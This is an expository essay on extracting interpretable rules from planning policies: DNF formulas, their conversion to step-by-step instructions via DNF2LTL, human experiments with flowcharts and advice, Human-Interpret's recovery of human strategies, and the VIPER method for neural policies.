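The limit also holds only for the starting conditions in the sample. One version of the opening rule stops if a 48 is showing anywhere, and another stops if the last node opened showed a 48. The two never differ when the web starts fully hidden, so a million rollouts would reduce the limit to 0.0003 percent. But if a round begins with one 48 already visible, the first version stops immediately, while the second starts clicking because the player has not opened anything yet. They disagree in every such round.

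A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing some starting states deliberately, for example by revealing a few nodes in advance or by filling the web with bad values. These rollouts don't show how often disagreements occur in normal play, so they should be counted separately. The puzzle is small enough that, instead of sampling, a program can compare the formula with the optimal policy's table in all 244 million belief states. Larger problems have too many states for this.

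### Proofs about the rule

Formal verification covers every state without visiting them one by one. The researcher specifies a property and a model of the environment, and software either proves that the property always holds or finds a case where it fails. This is far easier for a short formula than for a large neural network, which was the main reason Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees.

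A useful property to prove about the opening rule is that the player never makes more than six clicks. The formula accepts a click only on a hidden end node, and each click opens one end node permanently. There are only six end nodes, so after at most six clicks the formula accepts nothing and the search ends. The proof doesn't depend on the rewards or their probabilities, so it covers every possible board, including those that no sample contained. It does depend on the model's assumption that opened nodes stay open.

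The property proved for the rule doesn't hold for the optimal policy that the rule describes. That policy makes at least seven clicks in about 12 percent of rounds, when it opens all six end nodes and then inspects an inner node to break a tie. The rule and the policy differ in this way even though the rule earns 99.3 percent of the optimal return.

To transfer the guarantee completely, a researcher would have to prove that the formula accepts every action the policy can take in every state it can reach. If the policy is a neural network, that means verifying the network, the difficult task that extraction was supposed to avoid.

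A weaker, statistical guarantee is available without it. Assume that every possible rollout of the rule has the property. If the formula accepts every action in a rollout of the policy, the rule could have produced the same rollout, so that rollout has the property too. The policy's violation rate is therefore at most the fraction of its rollouts that contain an action the formula rejects. If the formula accepts every action in 10,000 runs of the policy, that fraction is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, for the starting conditions in the sample. For the optimal policy in the puzzle, the violation rate and this fraction are both about 12 percent, so the bound can't be improved in general.

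Only the policy's own rollouts support this argument. The rule's rollouts would never include the extra clicks, so even perfect agreement in them would not help. Agreement can differ greatly between the two sets of rollouts. In the earlier comparison, the policy could have made every choice in the sibling rule's rollouts, but that rule rejected more than a quarter of the choices in the policy's rollouts.

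Someone who needs a guarantee rather than a description can avoid the transfer by using the rule in place of the policy. In the puzzle, this loses 0.28 points per round, but the proof then applies to any program that follows the formula. It doesn't apply to a person who reads the rule as a sentence, because they may misunderstand it.

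## Turning the formula into instructions and testing them on people

A program can easily test every possible click against a DNF formula before choosing one, but a person would have to do this by hand. In the AI-Interpret paper, Skirzyński and colleagues therefore translated their formulas into flowcharts. Each flowchart consists of yes-or-no questions about one node and ends in "Click it" or "Don't click it". For example, the predicate `is_previous_observed_max` became "Was the previously observed value a 48?"

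A flowchart can only check a click the reader has already thought of. If the result is "Don't click it", the reader has to think of another node and start again. With the opening rule, someone who proposes nodes at random needs nearly two attempts on average to find an acceptable first click. To finish, the reader has to be sure that the flowchart would reject every remaining node.

In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) expected people to do better with instructions that specify what to open, in what order, and for how long. Their algorithm, DNF2LTL, converts a DNF formula into such steps, and Human-Interpret uses it to produce its procedural formulas. LTL stands for *linear temporal logic*, a logic for statements about sequences.

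### NEXT, UNTIL and UNLESS

A DNF formula is true or false of one state-action pair. An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of them, such as a rollout. For two formulas α and β, the basic definitions are:

- NEXT α is true at step t if α is true at step t + 1.
- α UNTIL β is true at step t if β is true at some step k ≥ t, and α is true at every step from t to k − 1.

In the short rollout from the first section, a player opens end nodes showing −24, 24 and 48 and then stops. The formula "the click is on a hidden end node UNTIL a 48 is showing" is true of this rollout, because all three clicks are on hidden end nodes and a 48 is showing at step 4.

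This definition differs slightly from the everyday meaning of "until". It requires β to become true at some point, so the formula is false in the 18 percent of rounds where no 48 turns up, even if the player makes no mistakes. To cover those rounds, it needs a longer condition, such as "a 48 is showing or all end nodes are open". The formula also doesn't restrict what happens after β, so it is true of a player who finds a 48 and keeps opening end nodes, whereas someone reading the English instruction would stop.

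Textbooks usually define α UNLESS β as a weaker UNTIL, in which β may never become true. In DNF2LTL, UNLESS cancels a step: if the condition holds, the player stops instead of carrying the step out. The sibling-by-sibling version of the opening rule uses it in this way:

1. Open an end node.
2. Unless that node showed a 48, open its sibling.
3. Go back to step 1, unless all end nodes are open or the last one showed a 48.

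Becker and colleagues add two operators of their own. HOLD, which Human-Interpret prints as "UNTIL IT STOPS APPLYING", means that a formula is true at least once and later becomes false. It is an abbreviation, since standard LTL can express this with UNTIL and negation. LOOP sends the reader back to an earlier step, which standard LTL cannot express in general. For example, the instructions "open any node, then open an end node, then start again" restrict every second click and leave the others free. Pierre Wolper proved in the early 1980s that no single LTL formula can express such a condition for sequences of all lengths. The puzzle allows at most twelve clicks, so one could write out all the steps instead, but the instructions would be much longer.

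### From alternatives to steps

DNF2LTL needs the rollouts as well as the formula, because a DNF formula doesn't list its alternatives in any order. The rule from the first section that opens the three nodes next to the start and then anything else has two alternatives:

- A: the click is on a hidden level-1 node, and at least one level-1 node is still hidden.
- B: the click is on any hidden node, and all level-1 nodes are open.

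Suppose a rollout opens the level-1 nodes, which show −2, 4 and 2, and then two other nodes. The table shows what is true at each click, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Click | A | B | A positive value is showing | All level-1 nodes are open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The conversion then goes as follows:

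1. *Split the formula.* DNF2LTL separates the alternatives and removes predicates that are on a list of unwanted ones, such as those built with `all`. If the conversion fails later, it tries again with the full formula.
2. *Find the order.* It looks for moments when one alternative stops applying and another starts. Here A gives way to B at click 4. If the rollouts return to an earlier alternative, the sequence ends in a LOOP.
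3. *Choose the stopping conditions.* It looks for a test that is false as long as A applies and true when B takes over. "All level-1 nodes are open" fits. "A positive value is showing" doesn't, because it becomes true while A still applies.
4. *Join the steps.* It connects them with NEXT.

The researcher lists candidate stopping conditions in advance, and the algorithm can also join two of them with OR. If several fit, it picks the one under which the rollouts are most probable. If none fits, it uses HOLD. When some rollouts end before reaching the last step, it adds an UNLESS condition, which it finds in a similar way. In the printed pseudocode, each new step overwrites the previous one, so a reimplementation should follow the paper's text here instead.

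More than one condition can fit the rollouts equally well. The vocabulary also includes a test for whether at least n nodes are open, and for n = 3 this test becomes true at click 4 too. The two conditions differ once a reader makes a mistake. Someone who opens a level-2 node by accident and then two level-1 nodes has three nodes open, so under this test they would move on with one level-1 node still hidden.

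### Pruning can change the rule

After the conversion, DNF2LTL tries to shorten the result by going through the predicates one by one and removing a predicate if the rollouts become more probable without it. If the rollouts follow several different orders, the algorithm creates a separate formula for each and returns only the one with the highest likelihood after pruning, so the instructions leave out the other orders.

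Likelihood isn't a good test of whether a predicate is unnecessary. Removing a predicate can only let the formula accept more actions. If the predicate was useful, removing it makes each demonstrated action less probable. Without `is_leaf`, for example, the opening rule accepts twelve nodes at the start instead of six. If the predicate was superfluous, the accepted actions and the likelihood stay the same. Removing a predicate can make the rollouts more probable only if the predicate rejects some of the demonstrated actions. As Becker and colleagues describe the criterion, pruning therefore removes predicates that contradict the data and keeps redundant ones.

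The two-part rule shows how much this can matter. In the Human-Interpret paper, Skirzyński and colleagues give the converted formula, which is essentially

`not(is_observed) and is_root UNTIL all_roots_observed THEN True UNTIL IT STOPS APPLYING`

Alternative B has become `True`, which accepts every action, including stopping. The English version of this step reads "Terminate or click on some random nodes and then terminate." But the original formula accepts another click as long as any node is hidden, so its rule-induced policy opens all twelve nodes, while the instructions let the player stop after three. If the rollouts also stopped early, the instructions describe them better than the formula did. However, the formula's measured return and agreement don't carry over to the instructions, so the procedural version needs to be tested separately.

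### Translating the steps into English

The last stage uses a dictionary with an English phrase for each predicate and a template for each operator:

| Part of the formula | English template |
|---|---|
| Predicate | An action word, followed by a description of the nodes |
| Negated predicate | An entry in a list headed "Do not …" |
| UNTIL c | "Repeat this step until c" |
| UNLESS c | "Unless c, in which case stop at the previous step" |
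| HOLD | "Repeat this step as long as possible" |
| LOOP | "GOTO step n" |

For the increasing-variance puzzle, Becker and colleagues obtained the formula

`among(not(is_observed), has_largest_depth) UNTIL (are_leaves_observed or is_previous_observed_max)`

Under this rule, the player opens the deepest hidden nodes until all end nodes are open or the last one opened showed a 48. Stopping once all end nodes are open prevents the needless clicks on inner nodes that the flowchart for this puzzle probably allows, so the rule earns as much as the opening rule.

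To use the formula in another task, Becker and colleagues changed only the dictionary. For a road-trip planning game, the action became "look up", the nodes became hotels, and the rewards became prices. The first instruction was then to "look up the prices of the most distant hotels" that the player hadn't looked up yet. They tried several wordings in pilot studies and kept the one that people followed most closely.

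Human-Interpret's dictionary is meant for researchers and uses terms from graph theory, such as "leaves" and "roots". Its output is worth checking against the formulas. In the preprint's appendix, the second step of the sibling-by-sibling formula requires the last node to have shown the highest value, while the English text requires it to have been a sibling. The English version makes sense, so the error is probably in the printed formula.

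### Can people follow the flowcharts?

Skirzyński and colleagues tested the three flowcharts in separate online experiments. Over ten test rounds in each experiment, some participants had the flowchart next to the puzzle and a control group planned without help. The researchers measured how many points a participant's clicks were worth and what share of the clicks the flowchart allowed. They called this share *click agreement* and counted missing clicks as disagreements.

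| Version | Participants analysed | Median click agreement, without and with flowchart | Median score, without and with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | 157 | 46.6%, 74.1% | 33.25, 36.80 |
| Decreasing variance | 146 | 44.7%, 65.7% | 22.85, 24.45 |
| Constant variance | 119 | 33.5%, 54.0% | 4.00, 6.20 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in score in the decreasing-variance version (p = 0.14). That version has the large rewards next to the start, where people tend to look first even without the flowchart, so they had less to learn from it.

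The flowchart for constant variance was the hardest, and participants got much more help with it. Both groups practised answering the flowchart's questions until they got at least 75 percent right or reached the limit of ten training rounds. In the test, the flowchart group answered the questions on screen, one at a time. The session took 51 minutes on average, compared with about ten for the other two. Skirzyński and colleagues excluded 30 of the 149 people they recruited, who needed four or more attempts to pass a quiz. The result therefore applies to people who had learned the vocabulary, not to someone seeing the flowchart for the first time.

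Click agreement is hard to interpret because the groups had different goals. The researchers told the flowchart group to click what the chart allowed and paid them for doing so, but told the control group to score as many points as possible and paid them for points. A control participant who already knew the flowchart's strategy would have had no reason to follow it if they preferred another. The increase in agreement therefore combines the effects of having the flowchart, being willing to obey it, and being paid to obey it.

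The scores are better evidence because only the control group had a financial reason to score well, yet the flowchart group scored higher. People must have understood the charts well enough to carry out much of a good strategy. We can estimate how much by comparing both groups' mean scores with the score of a program that follows the rule. The flowchart group's mean was 56 percent of the way from the control group's mean to the program's score with increasing variance, 62 percent with constant variance, and 22 percent with decreasing variance.

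These gains don't show that people would choose to use a flowchart, or that they understood why its advice was good. The payment may also have affected how hard participants tried, since planning well takes attention and someone paid for each correct click has less reason to hurry.

### Flowcharts against feedback

The fourth experiment compared flowcharts with a form of teaching, with 440 participants across the three versions of the puzzle. Half used a flowchart. The other half planned on their own and, after their first move, saw a message about whether they had gone in the best direction. If they hadn't, they also had to wait, and the wait was longer the more points they had missed.

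Median click agreement was 49.8 percent with the flowcharts and 34.9 percent with feedback. The median scores were 20.10 and 14.25, although these figures mix three versions with very different scales. The flowcharts led to higher agreement and scores in the increasing-variance and constant-variance versions, but there was no significant difference in the decreasing-variance version. The flowchart group kept its advantage through all ten rounds, even as the feedback group gained practice.

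This kind of feedback is a weak comparison for the flowcharts. It is about the route, while the flowcharts are about clicks, so players are never told which node to open or when to stop. It can also penalise good planning. If a player finds a 48 with the first click and goes there, as the opening rule recommends, the player is still told that the move was wrong when another branch hides a 48 with better nodes on the way. Becker and colleagues mention a different tutor that responds to every click and has improved people's planning, even in a new environment. The experiment doesn't show whether flowcharts would do better than that tutor.

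The difference in payment was also still there: one group earned money for agreement and the other for points.

### Instructions against flowcharts

Becker and colleagues removed this difference when they compared flowcharts with step-by-step instructions. They told both groups to follow the description as exactly as possible. Everyone started with a $2 bonus and lost 20 cents for each round with a wrong click or an early exit.

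The 42 participants worked with the strategy for constant variance in a disguised version of the planning task. They didn't know that the numbers were rewards, and they couldn't choose a route. The program marked each node with colours to show which predicates were true of it, so nobody had to work out which path was currently best. Half the participants got the flowchart with colours in place of the predicates. The other half got two sentences telling them to open nodes marked both green and orange until a +10 turned up, and then those marked both blue and pink.

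| | Flowchart | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Median click agreement | 59.8% | 92.0% |
| Mean click agreement | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Time per round | 31.6 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Mean value of the clicks, in points | 5.5 | 6.6 |

The differences in agreement and time are significant, but the difference in points is not (p = 0.09). Agreement with the instructions rose by about 1.3 percentage points per round, while agreement with the flowchart hardly changed, so people apparently got better at following the instructions but not at using the flowchart.

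This is good evidence that the format matters, but the sample was small, and the researchers wrote the instructions by hand, so the experiment didn't test DNF2LTL's output. The colours also removed one of the main difficulties of using a real rule, deciding whether a predicate such as "lies on the best path" is true. The two descriptions may also have differed slightly in content. The original flowchart can send the player back to the lower levels after the end nodes above a +10, but the two sentences don't mention going back, which may explain part of their advantage.

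### Advice that people can ignore

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues let people decide whether to follow instructions from DNF2LTL. They analysed data from 109 people, 55 of whom saw the instructions, labelled as advice for earning a high bonus. Both groups were paid for how well they did in the task, so this design avoids the main problem of the flowchart experiments.

In the road-trip game, players looked for a cheap route to a city with an airport. Looking up a hotel price cost $10. Hotels on the way cost between $30 and $45, while most airport hotels cost between $260 and $380. One airport hotel, which players had to find, cost $20. In the mortgage game, players chose between three loans, each with separate interest rates for the first year, the next five years, and the 25 years after that. They could look at up to three rates for free.

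| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Road trip: share of early look-ups spent on airport cities | 35.1% | 63.8% |
| Road trip: click agreement | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Road trip: score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Mortgage: share of early clicks spent on long-term rates | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Mortgage: click agreement | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Mortgage: cheapest loan chosen | 46.8% | 80.7% |

All six differences are significant. The advice helped people who were free to ignore it. No group had a flowchart, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the step-by-step format.

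The mortgage results are more impressive, but they test only half of the rule, the advice to look at the long-term rates. Players could open three rates, and there were exactly three long-term rates, so they could open all of them. As Becker and colleagues note, the rule's condition for when to stop never came into play. With the distributions in the paper, someone who looks at all three long-term rates and picks the loan with the lowest one chooses the cheapest loan about 95 percent of the time.

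People followed the rule less closely in the road-trip game, where stopping did matter. Across both games, about a third of the participants' departures from the rule came after they had begun with a distant outcome, as advised. Two-thirds of these departures happened at the second click. "Repeat this step until" may be harder to follow than the step itself, although the experiment can't separate this from a deliberate choice to do something else.

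Participants also looked further ahead after rounds in which they had found the $20 hotel. They spent 74.7 percent of their early look-ups on airport cities in the next round, compared with 23.2 percent after other rounds. Only people who look at airport hotels can find the cheap one, and they would probably look there again anyway, so this difference doesn't show that success taught them the value of the strategy.

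### Following a rule and understanding it

People may have followed the advice because they saw why it worked or because an experimenter had recommended it. Becker and colleagues discuss both explanations and say their experiments can't distinguish between them. The advice stayed on screen in every round, and participants didn't have to plan without it afterwards. The researchers suggest asking participants why they followed the strategy and testing whether they understand its logic.

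Changing the environment would also test whether participants understood the advice or were only obeying it. The advice is good because the distant outcomes vary most. If the researchers made the outcomes at the start of the route vary most instead, and told participants so, those who understood the advice would look there first, while those who were only obeying it would keep opening the distant outcomes.

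None of these experiments asked people to predict what a policy would do, which readers need to be able to do when the rule is meant as an explanation. A test could show participants a partly opened web and ask for the policy's next click. Their answers would have to be scored against the rule, to measure how well they understood it, and against the policy, to measure how useful the rule is for prediction. These scores could differ because even a participant who understood the opening rule perfectly would miss the clicks that the optimal policy makes to break ties, which the rule doesn't predict.

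There is even less evidence for Human-Interpret. Skirzyński and colleagues call its descriptions about as understandable as those people write, but they don't report testing them on readers. In their two experiments, Becker and colleagues used instructions with one or two steps and no UNLESS or GOTO. Human-Interpret's sibling-by-sibling rule has both, along with 13 predicates. Skirzyński and colleagues summarize that rule in nine words as "Explore final outcomes until observing +48 sibling by sibling."

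## What the method recovered from records of human planning

The sibling-by-sibling rule is one of five that Human-Interpret produced from the clicks of 180 people playing the increasing-variance puzzle. Skirzyński and colleagues could compare the five rules with a list of strategies from an earlier manual analysis of the same experiment.

### The manual analysis

Jain and colleagues went through the recorded rounds one at a time, adding a strategy to their list whenever a round showed a pattern they had not yet named. They attributed rounds in which they saw no pattern to random clicking. The final list accounted for every round and had 79 strategies, which they grouped into 13 types.

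They wrote all 79 strategies as softmax policies and built a program, the "computational microscope", to measure how often people used each one. It assumes that a player uses one strategy per round and then either repeats it or switches to any other with equal probability. It works out the most probable sequence of strategies over the whole experiment from the player's clicks, so an ambiguous round tends to get the same label as its neighbours.

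Skirzyński and colleagues treat this analysis as the ground truth, which overstates its accuracy. When Jain and colleagues tested the program on simulated players who used strategies from the list, it named the right strategy in 80 percent of rounds and the right type in 92 percent. Real players may also use strategies that aren't on the list. But the labels do change with teaching as expected. Near-optimal planning made up 58 percent of rounds among participants who received feedback on every click, and 31 percent among those who received none.

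The two analyses are not fully independent, because Yash Raj Jain and Falk Lieder worked on both. They may also cover slightly different groups of people. Jain and colleagues report 164 participants instead of 180, and the percentages in their table of common strategies correspond to 176. These differences are too small to matter much for the comparison.

### Choosing the number of strategies

To choose among its 20 sets of rules, one for each number of clusters K from 1 to 20, Human-Interpret uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

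BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

p is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood of people's clicks under the rules and their error models. In this form, a lower value is better.

The formula penalises extra clusters only lightly. If the error rates are the only fitted parameters, each new cluster adds one parameter. With n = 5,400 sequences, the penalty for each is ln 5,400 ≈ 8.6, so a new cluster offsets this penalty if it raises ln L by 4.3 over the whole data set.

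The likelihood imposes a much larger penalty because it gives every rule the same weight, 1/K, however many people use it. Going from 10 rules to 11 lowers each weight from 1/10 to 1/11. For a sequence that only one of the old rules explains, this reduces the log-likelihood by ln(11/10) ≈ 0.095, which adds up to about 515 over 5,400 sequences. Suppose the eleventh rule describes a strategy that people use in 1 percent of rounds. To offset this loss, the new rule must make each of those 54 sequences about 15,000 times as probable as the old rules did. Few short click sequences allow such an improvement. The selection step is therefore biased against rare strategies, and fitting the weights along with the error rates would remove most of the bias.

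Skirzyński and colleagues exclude every set in which a cluster has no rule, because they see little use in a model that leaves some behaviour undescribed. This can eliminate even a set with nineteen good rules and only one cluster without a rule.

The last step is the vote, which keeps a strategy if at least seven of ten runs find it.

### The five strategies

The typical output, which Skirzyński and colleagues call the median run, contains five strategies. For each strategy, the table lists its size in the automatic and manual analyses, its agreement with the fitted policy, the share of people's actions it allows, and its fit per operation.

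| Strategy | Automatic share | Manual share | Agreement with policy | Actions allowed | Fit per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open end nodes in any order until a 48 shows | 16.7% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% | 75% |
| Open end nodes sibling by sibling until a 48 shows | 31% | 0.36% | 98% | 89% | 77% |
| Do not click | 22.6% | 13.2% | 100% | 46% | 26% |
| Click anything or stop | 4.3% | 1.2% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
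| Open all end nodes sibling by sibling | 6.3% | no match | 73% | 61% | 36% |

The first four have counterparts on the manual list. One of these matches means little, because "click anything or stop" fits any behaviour. In both analyses it is the leftover category. The other three are the opening rule in two search orders and the strategy of not planning.

Skirzyński and colleagues' best estimates of the average fit are about 85 percent agreement between rules and policies and about 65 percent fit to people's clicks. The rows above average 82 and 63 percent, or 92 and 60 percent when weighted by size, so the published figures probably come from averaging over individual clusters in some other way. The fit also varies widely from rule to rule. The rules for the two versions of the opening strategy fit people well, but the rule for not planning fits them badly.

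Skirzyński and colleagues also report that the four matched strategies account for 51.3 percent of people's planning operations. Up to rounding, this is the sum of the manual shares (36.6 + 0.36 + 1.2 + 13.2), which Jain and colleagues give as shares of rounds, not clicks. The two largest shares make up 97 percent of the total. The figure doesn't depend on how well the automatic rules fit. For example, "Do not click" adds its full 13.2 points even though it forbids more than half of the actions in its own cluster.

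### Rebuilding the scores

To measure reliability, Skirzyński and colleagues ran the clustering and description steps 21 times. The runs produced 21 different strategies in all, of which they matched ten to the manual list. The vote then sorted these 21 as follows:

| | On the manual list | Not on the manual list |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the vote | 4 | 1 |
| Rejected by the vote | 6 | 10 |

The published scores follow from these counts:

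- Precision, the share of kept strategies that are correct, is 4/5 = 0.80.
- Recall, the share of correct strategies that the vote kept, is 4/10 = 0.40.
- Accuracy, the share of all 21 that the vote sorted correctly, is 14/21 = 0.67.

In their preprint's discussion section, Skirzyński and colleagues mistakenly call the 80 percent figure recall, and one of their tables swaps the two column headings. The full list in the appendix also appears to mark eleven strategies as matched instead of ten. With eleven matches, recall would be 36 percent and accuracy 62 percent.

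Recall here is the share of Human-Interpret's own correct discoveries that survive the vote, not the share of all human strategies that it can find. All ten strategies in the denominator are ones it had found in at least one run. The output contains 4 of the 79 strategies on the full manual list, or 5 percent. That comparison is harsh, though, because many of the 79 are rare and no run could return more than 20.

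Accuracy is even harder to interpret because it counts rejecting the method's own mistakes as a success. Rejecting every strategy would give an accuracy of 11/21, or 52 percent. If the runs had produced ten more useless strategies, each found only once, accuracy would have risen to 24/31, or 77 percent, even though the method's output would have been the same.

The threshold of seven also comes from these runs. There are 352,716 ways to choose ten of the 21 runs. Skirzyński and colleagues used 70 percent of these combinations to pick the threshold with the highest accuracy and the other 30 percent to test it. But two random combinations share almost five runs on average, and all the runs describe the same 5,400 click sequences. The standard errors in the paper are tiny because there are so many combinations, but these all come from only 21 runs and one experiment. The group's software includes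 clicks from three more experiments, which would make a better test of the threshold.

The method's stability, the share of its outputs that equal the median output, is 79.5 percent. Someone who repeats the analysis therefore has about an 80 percent chance of getting the five strategies in the table. Skirzyński and colleagues also interpret this figure as the chance that two runs agree with each other, but that chance is lower. Two runs both give the median output with probability 0.795² ≈ 0.63, and agreement on some other output can add at most 0.04.

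### Tracing the errors to their stage

Human-Interpret works in stages, so a bad description can come from the clustering, the conversion to a uniform policy, the search for a formula, the translation into steps, or the vote. The measures of fit help to identify which stage caused the problem.

The rule "Do not click" agrees perfectly with the converted policy, so the search for a formula succeeded, but the rule allows only 46 percent of the actions people in the cluster took. Stopping is the only action it allows, and this happens exactly once per round. The average round in the cluster must therefore contain about 1/0.46 ≈ 2.2 actions, including 1.2 clicks, so many of these people were planning a little.

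The fit per operation is lower still, at 26 percent, because the mismatch lowers it twice. Only 46 percent of the actions follow the rule, and an error model fitted to such a cluster assigns those actions a probability of about 0.46. Multiplying the two gives 0.21, and the small probabilities of the clicks the rule forbids add about 0.02.

Skirzyński and colleagues blame the clustering, which they think grouped rounds that were too different for one softmax policy. The conversion is an equally plausible cause, since it can turn a policy that usually opens at least one node into one that never does. A researcher could test this by computing the likelihood of the cluster's clicks under the softmax policy before the conversion. If the softmax policy predicts the clicks well, the conversion is the cause.

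The rule that opens every end node sibling by sibling lost its stopping condition at a later stage. Because this happened in repeated runs, Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the loss to a gap in the vocabulary. That can't be the whole explanation if the lost condition was "until a 48 shows", because the other sibling rule contains that condition and uses the same vocabulary. The explanation would make sense for a condition such as two 24s in a row, for which the vocabulary has no predicate.

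The condition may also have disappeared during the translation into steps. The rule ends with "Repeat this step as long as possible", which DNF2LTL uses when it finds no suitable stopping condition. The formula from before the translation would show whether the condition was still there. The check on return would not have caught the loss at either point, because losing the condition produces a divergence of only 0.07, below the limit of 0.2.

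This error also shows a weakness of the vote, which filters out accidental errors but can accept one that recurs across runs. Over the 21 runs, 18 clusters received the faulty rule. Best-first search and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, are both on the manual list, but the vote normally rejects them because each appeared in only seven clusters. All six misses in the table of counts are of this kind. The scores don't include strategies that no run finds, such as stopping after two 24s.

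### How many people search sibling by sibling?

The two analyses disagree most about the order in which people open the end nodes. Human-Interpret assigns 31 percent of the data to the sibling-by-sibling strategy, while the manual analysis assigns it 0.36 percent. Their totals for the two search orders are much closer, at 47.7 and 37 percent.

Skirzyński and colleagues argue that the manual analysis is wrong. Opening siblings in turn is a special case of opening end nodes in any order, so the microscope could easily have put sibling searches under the broader label. They also find that the sibling rule fits the clicks in this cluster significantly better than the strategies the microscope assigned.

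A share of 0.36 percent is about 19 rounds. Players who open end nodes in random order and stop at a 48 will follow the sibling order exactly by chance in about 9 percent of their rounds, not counting those with a single click. If 36.6 percent of all rounds came from such players, about 185 rounds would look like sibling searches by chance alone. The microscope evidently didn't label rounds by their appearance, so its 0.36 percent is a poor measure of how often people clicked in this order.

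Human-Interpret may instead have exaggerated a mild habit, because its conversion step turns even a slight preference for siblings into a strict order. The 98 percent agreement between rule and policy is not evidence against this, because the policy had already been converted. The manual counterpart also has a milder name, which describes a "preference" for nodes in the same part of the web.

The share of allowed actions is more informative. The sibling rule allows 89 percent of the actions in this cluster, compared with about 73 percent if players chose in random order. So these people did favour siblings, although the 89 percent is somewhat inflated because the clustering groups similar rounds. Random order also can't explain the size of the cluster. Counting single clicks, about 34 percent of a random-order player's rounds would be compatible with the sibling order, but Human-Interpret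 puts 65 percent of the rounds from the two strategies in the sibling cluster.

The true share is therefore probably well above 0.36 percent, but it could be well below 31 percent. Counting how often the second end node a player opens is the sibling of the first, in rounds where the first doesn't show a 48 and the player opens another, would narrow it down. The rate would be about 20 percent if players chose at random and nearly 100 percent if they strictly followed sibling order. A rate in between could come from a mixture of two groups or from one group with a mild preference, and looking at each player separately would distinguish these.

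Even a strict order wouldn't prove that people plan in this way. Siblings are close together on the screen and both orders earn the same number of points, so people might just move the mouse to the nearest hidden node because it is less work.

### Twenty days against 120

The automatic analysis took about 20 days, including a day for reading the results, compared with about 120 days for the manual analysis. Skirzyński and colleagues describe this as a sixfold reduction in time, or twentyfold if the vocabulary already exists.

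The manual analysis found 79 strategies, taking about a day and a half per strategy, while the automatic analysis found four correct ones, taking five days per strategy. The manual strategies also predict people better, giving the average click a probability of 0.43, compared with 0.31 for the automatic rules. Both predict far better than random choice, by factors of about 3.9 and 3.0. The automatic analysis also relied partly on the manual one, which supplied the correct answers for tuning the vote.

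The method still saves time for someone who wants only the most common strategies. The researchers presumably spent most of the 120 days reading click sequences, and a computer can repeat its part of the analysis on a new experiment while they do something else.

More computation might not close the gap. Skirzyński and colleagues estimate that allowing up to 80 clusters would take about four times as long, or roughly 20 days. But with all rules weighted equally, most of the extra clusters would be unlikely to pass the selection. AI-Interpret also used only 67 percent of the demonstrations from the fitted policies. Smaller clusters might raise that share, because they should be more uniform and so require it to set aside fewer demonstrations.

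### Extensions and newer approaches

Skirzyński and colleagues propose using Human-Interpret to supply the list of strategies for the microscope, which would then label each round. The labels would show how a person's strategy changed over time, which Human-Interpret cannot show because it does not use the order of the rounds. Jain and colleagues followed people as they learned, using the manual list. Players without feedback often began by planning little or looking only at the nearest nodes, then moved on to searching the end nodes. With a list of five strategies, the microscope would fail to identify many of the intermediate stages and would probably assign those rounds to the closest of the five.

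The group has also proposed a version that relies on a researcher. It would flag rounds that the rules predict hardly better than random clicking. The researcher would examine these rounds, add predicates, and run the method again until the number of flagged rounds stopped falling. Unlike the earlier plan for improving the vocabulary, this doesn't require a finished manual analysis. It would catch behaviour that no rule describes, but could overlook a rule that is half right. Suppose a player opens three end nodes, finds a 48, and stops. The rule "open all end nodes in any order" gives these four actions an average probability of about 0.15, even though it forbids the last one. Random choice gives them 0.09, so the round might not be flagged.

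Other researchers now use language models to write the description directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) search for short programs that predict choices. A language model writes candidate programs, the system scores them on recorded behaviour, and the language model writes new ones based on the best so far. They applied this to humans, rats and fruit flies learning which options were rewarded. For all three species, the programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written by hand.

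This approach avoids several of the faults above. It needs no fixed list of predicates, and a program can store earlier events, so it could in principle express "stop after two 24s in a row". The system also scores programs directly on the recorded choices, so no conversion step can turn a slight preference into a strict rule. But such programs usually contain fitted numbers, such as a learning rate, so a person can't follow them as instructions. A language model was also trained on much of the psychological literature, so a familiar strategy it proposes is weaker evidence than an independent rediscovery would be. The Mouselab clicks would be a good test of this approach, because researchers could compare its programs with both the manual list and the five rules.

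## Extracting rules from neural control policies

When the interpreted policy is a neural network that plays a game or controls a machine, a researcher can run it on any state to see what action it would take, which isn't possible with recorded clicks. Papers on such networks call the interpreted policy the *teacher* and the rule fitted to it the *student*.

Other parts of the task become harder. A round of the planning puzzle has at most thirteen decisions, but a game of Pong has thousands, so small errors can add up over many more decisions. The states are lists of measurements, such as positions and speeds, and the basic predicate compares a measurement with a threshold, as in "the ball's height is above 0.3".

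### VIPER

VIPER, the 2018 algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, fits a decision tree to a network. It follows the DAgger loop and adds a weight for how costly a mistake would be:

1. Run the teacher and record each state together with the teacher's action.
2. Give each state s the weight ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the expected return if the teacher continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the teacher takes over after action a.
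3. Draw a new sample of states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree, ask the teacher what it would do in the states that the tree reaches, add the answers to the data, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best one.

Suppose the ball in Pong is flying away from the player, and the three possible moves are worth 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9. The state's weight is the gap between the best and worst moves, which is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the moves are worth 5.0, 4.9 and 4.0, the weight is 1, so this state is ten times as likely to be sampled. However, because the weight depends only on this gap, the fitting step counts picking the move worth 4.9 as heavily as picking the move worth 4.0, even though the first error loses very little.

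Many networks output only action probabilities, not values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability as Q. The weight is then large wherever the network assigns some action a very low probability, even if a mistake there would do little harm.

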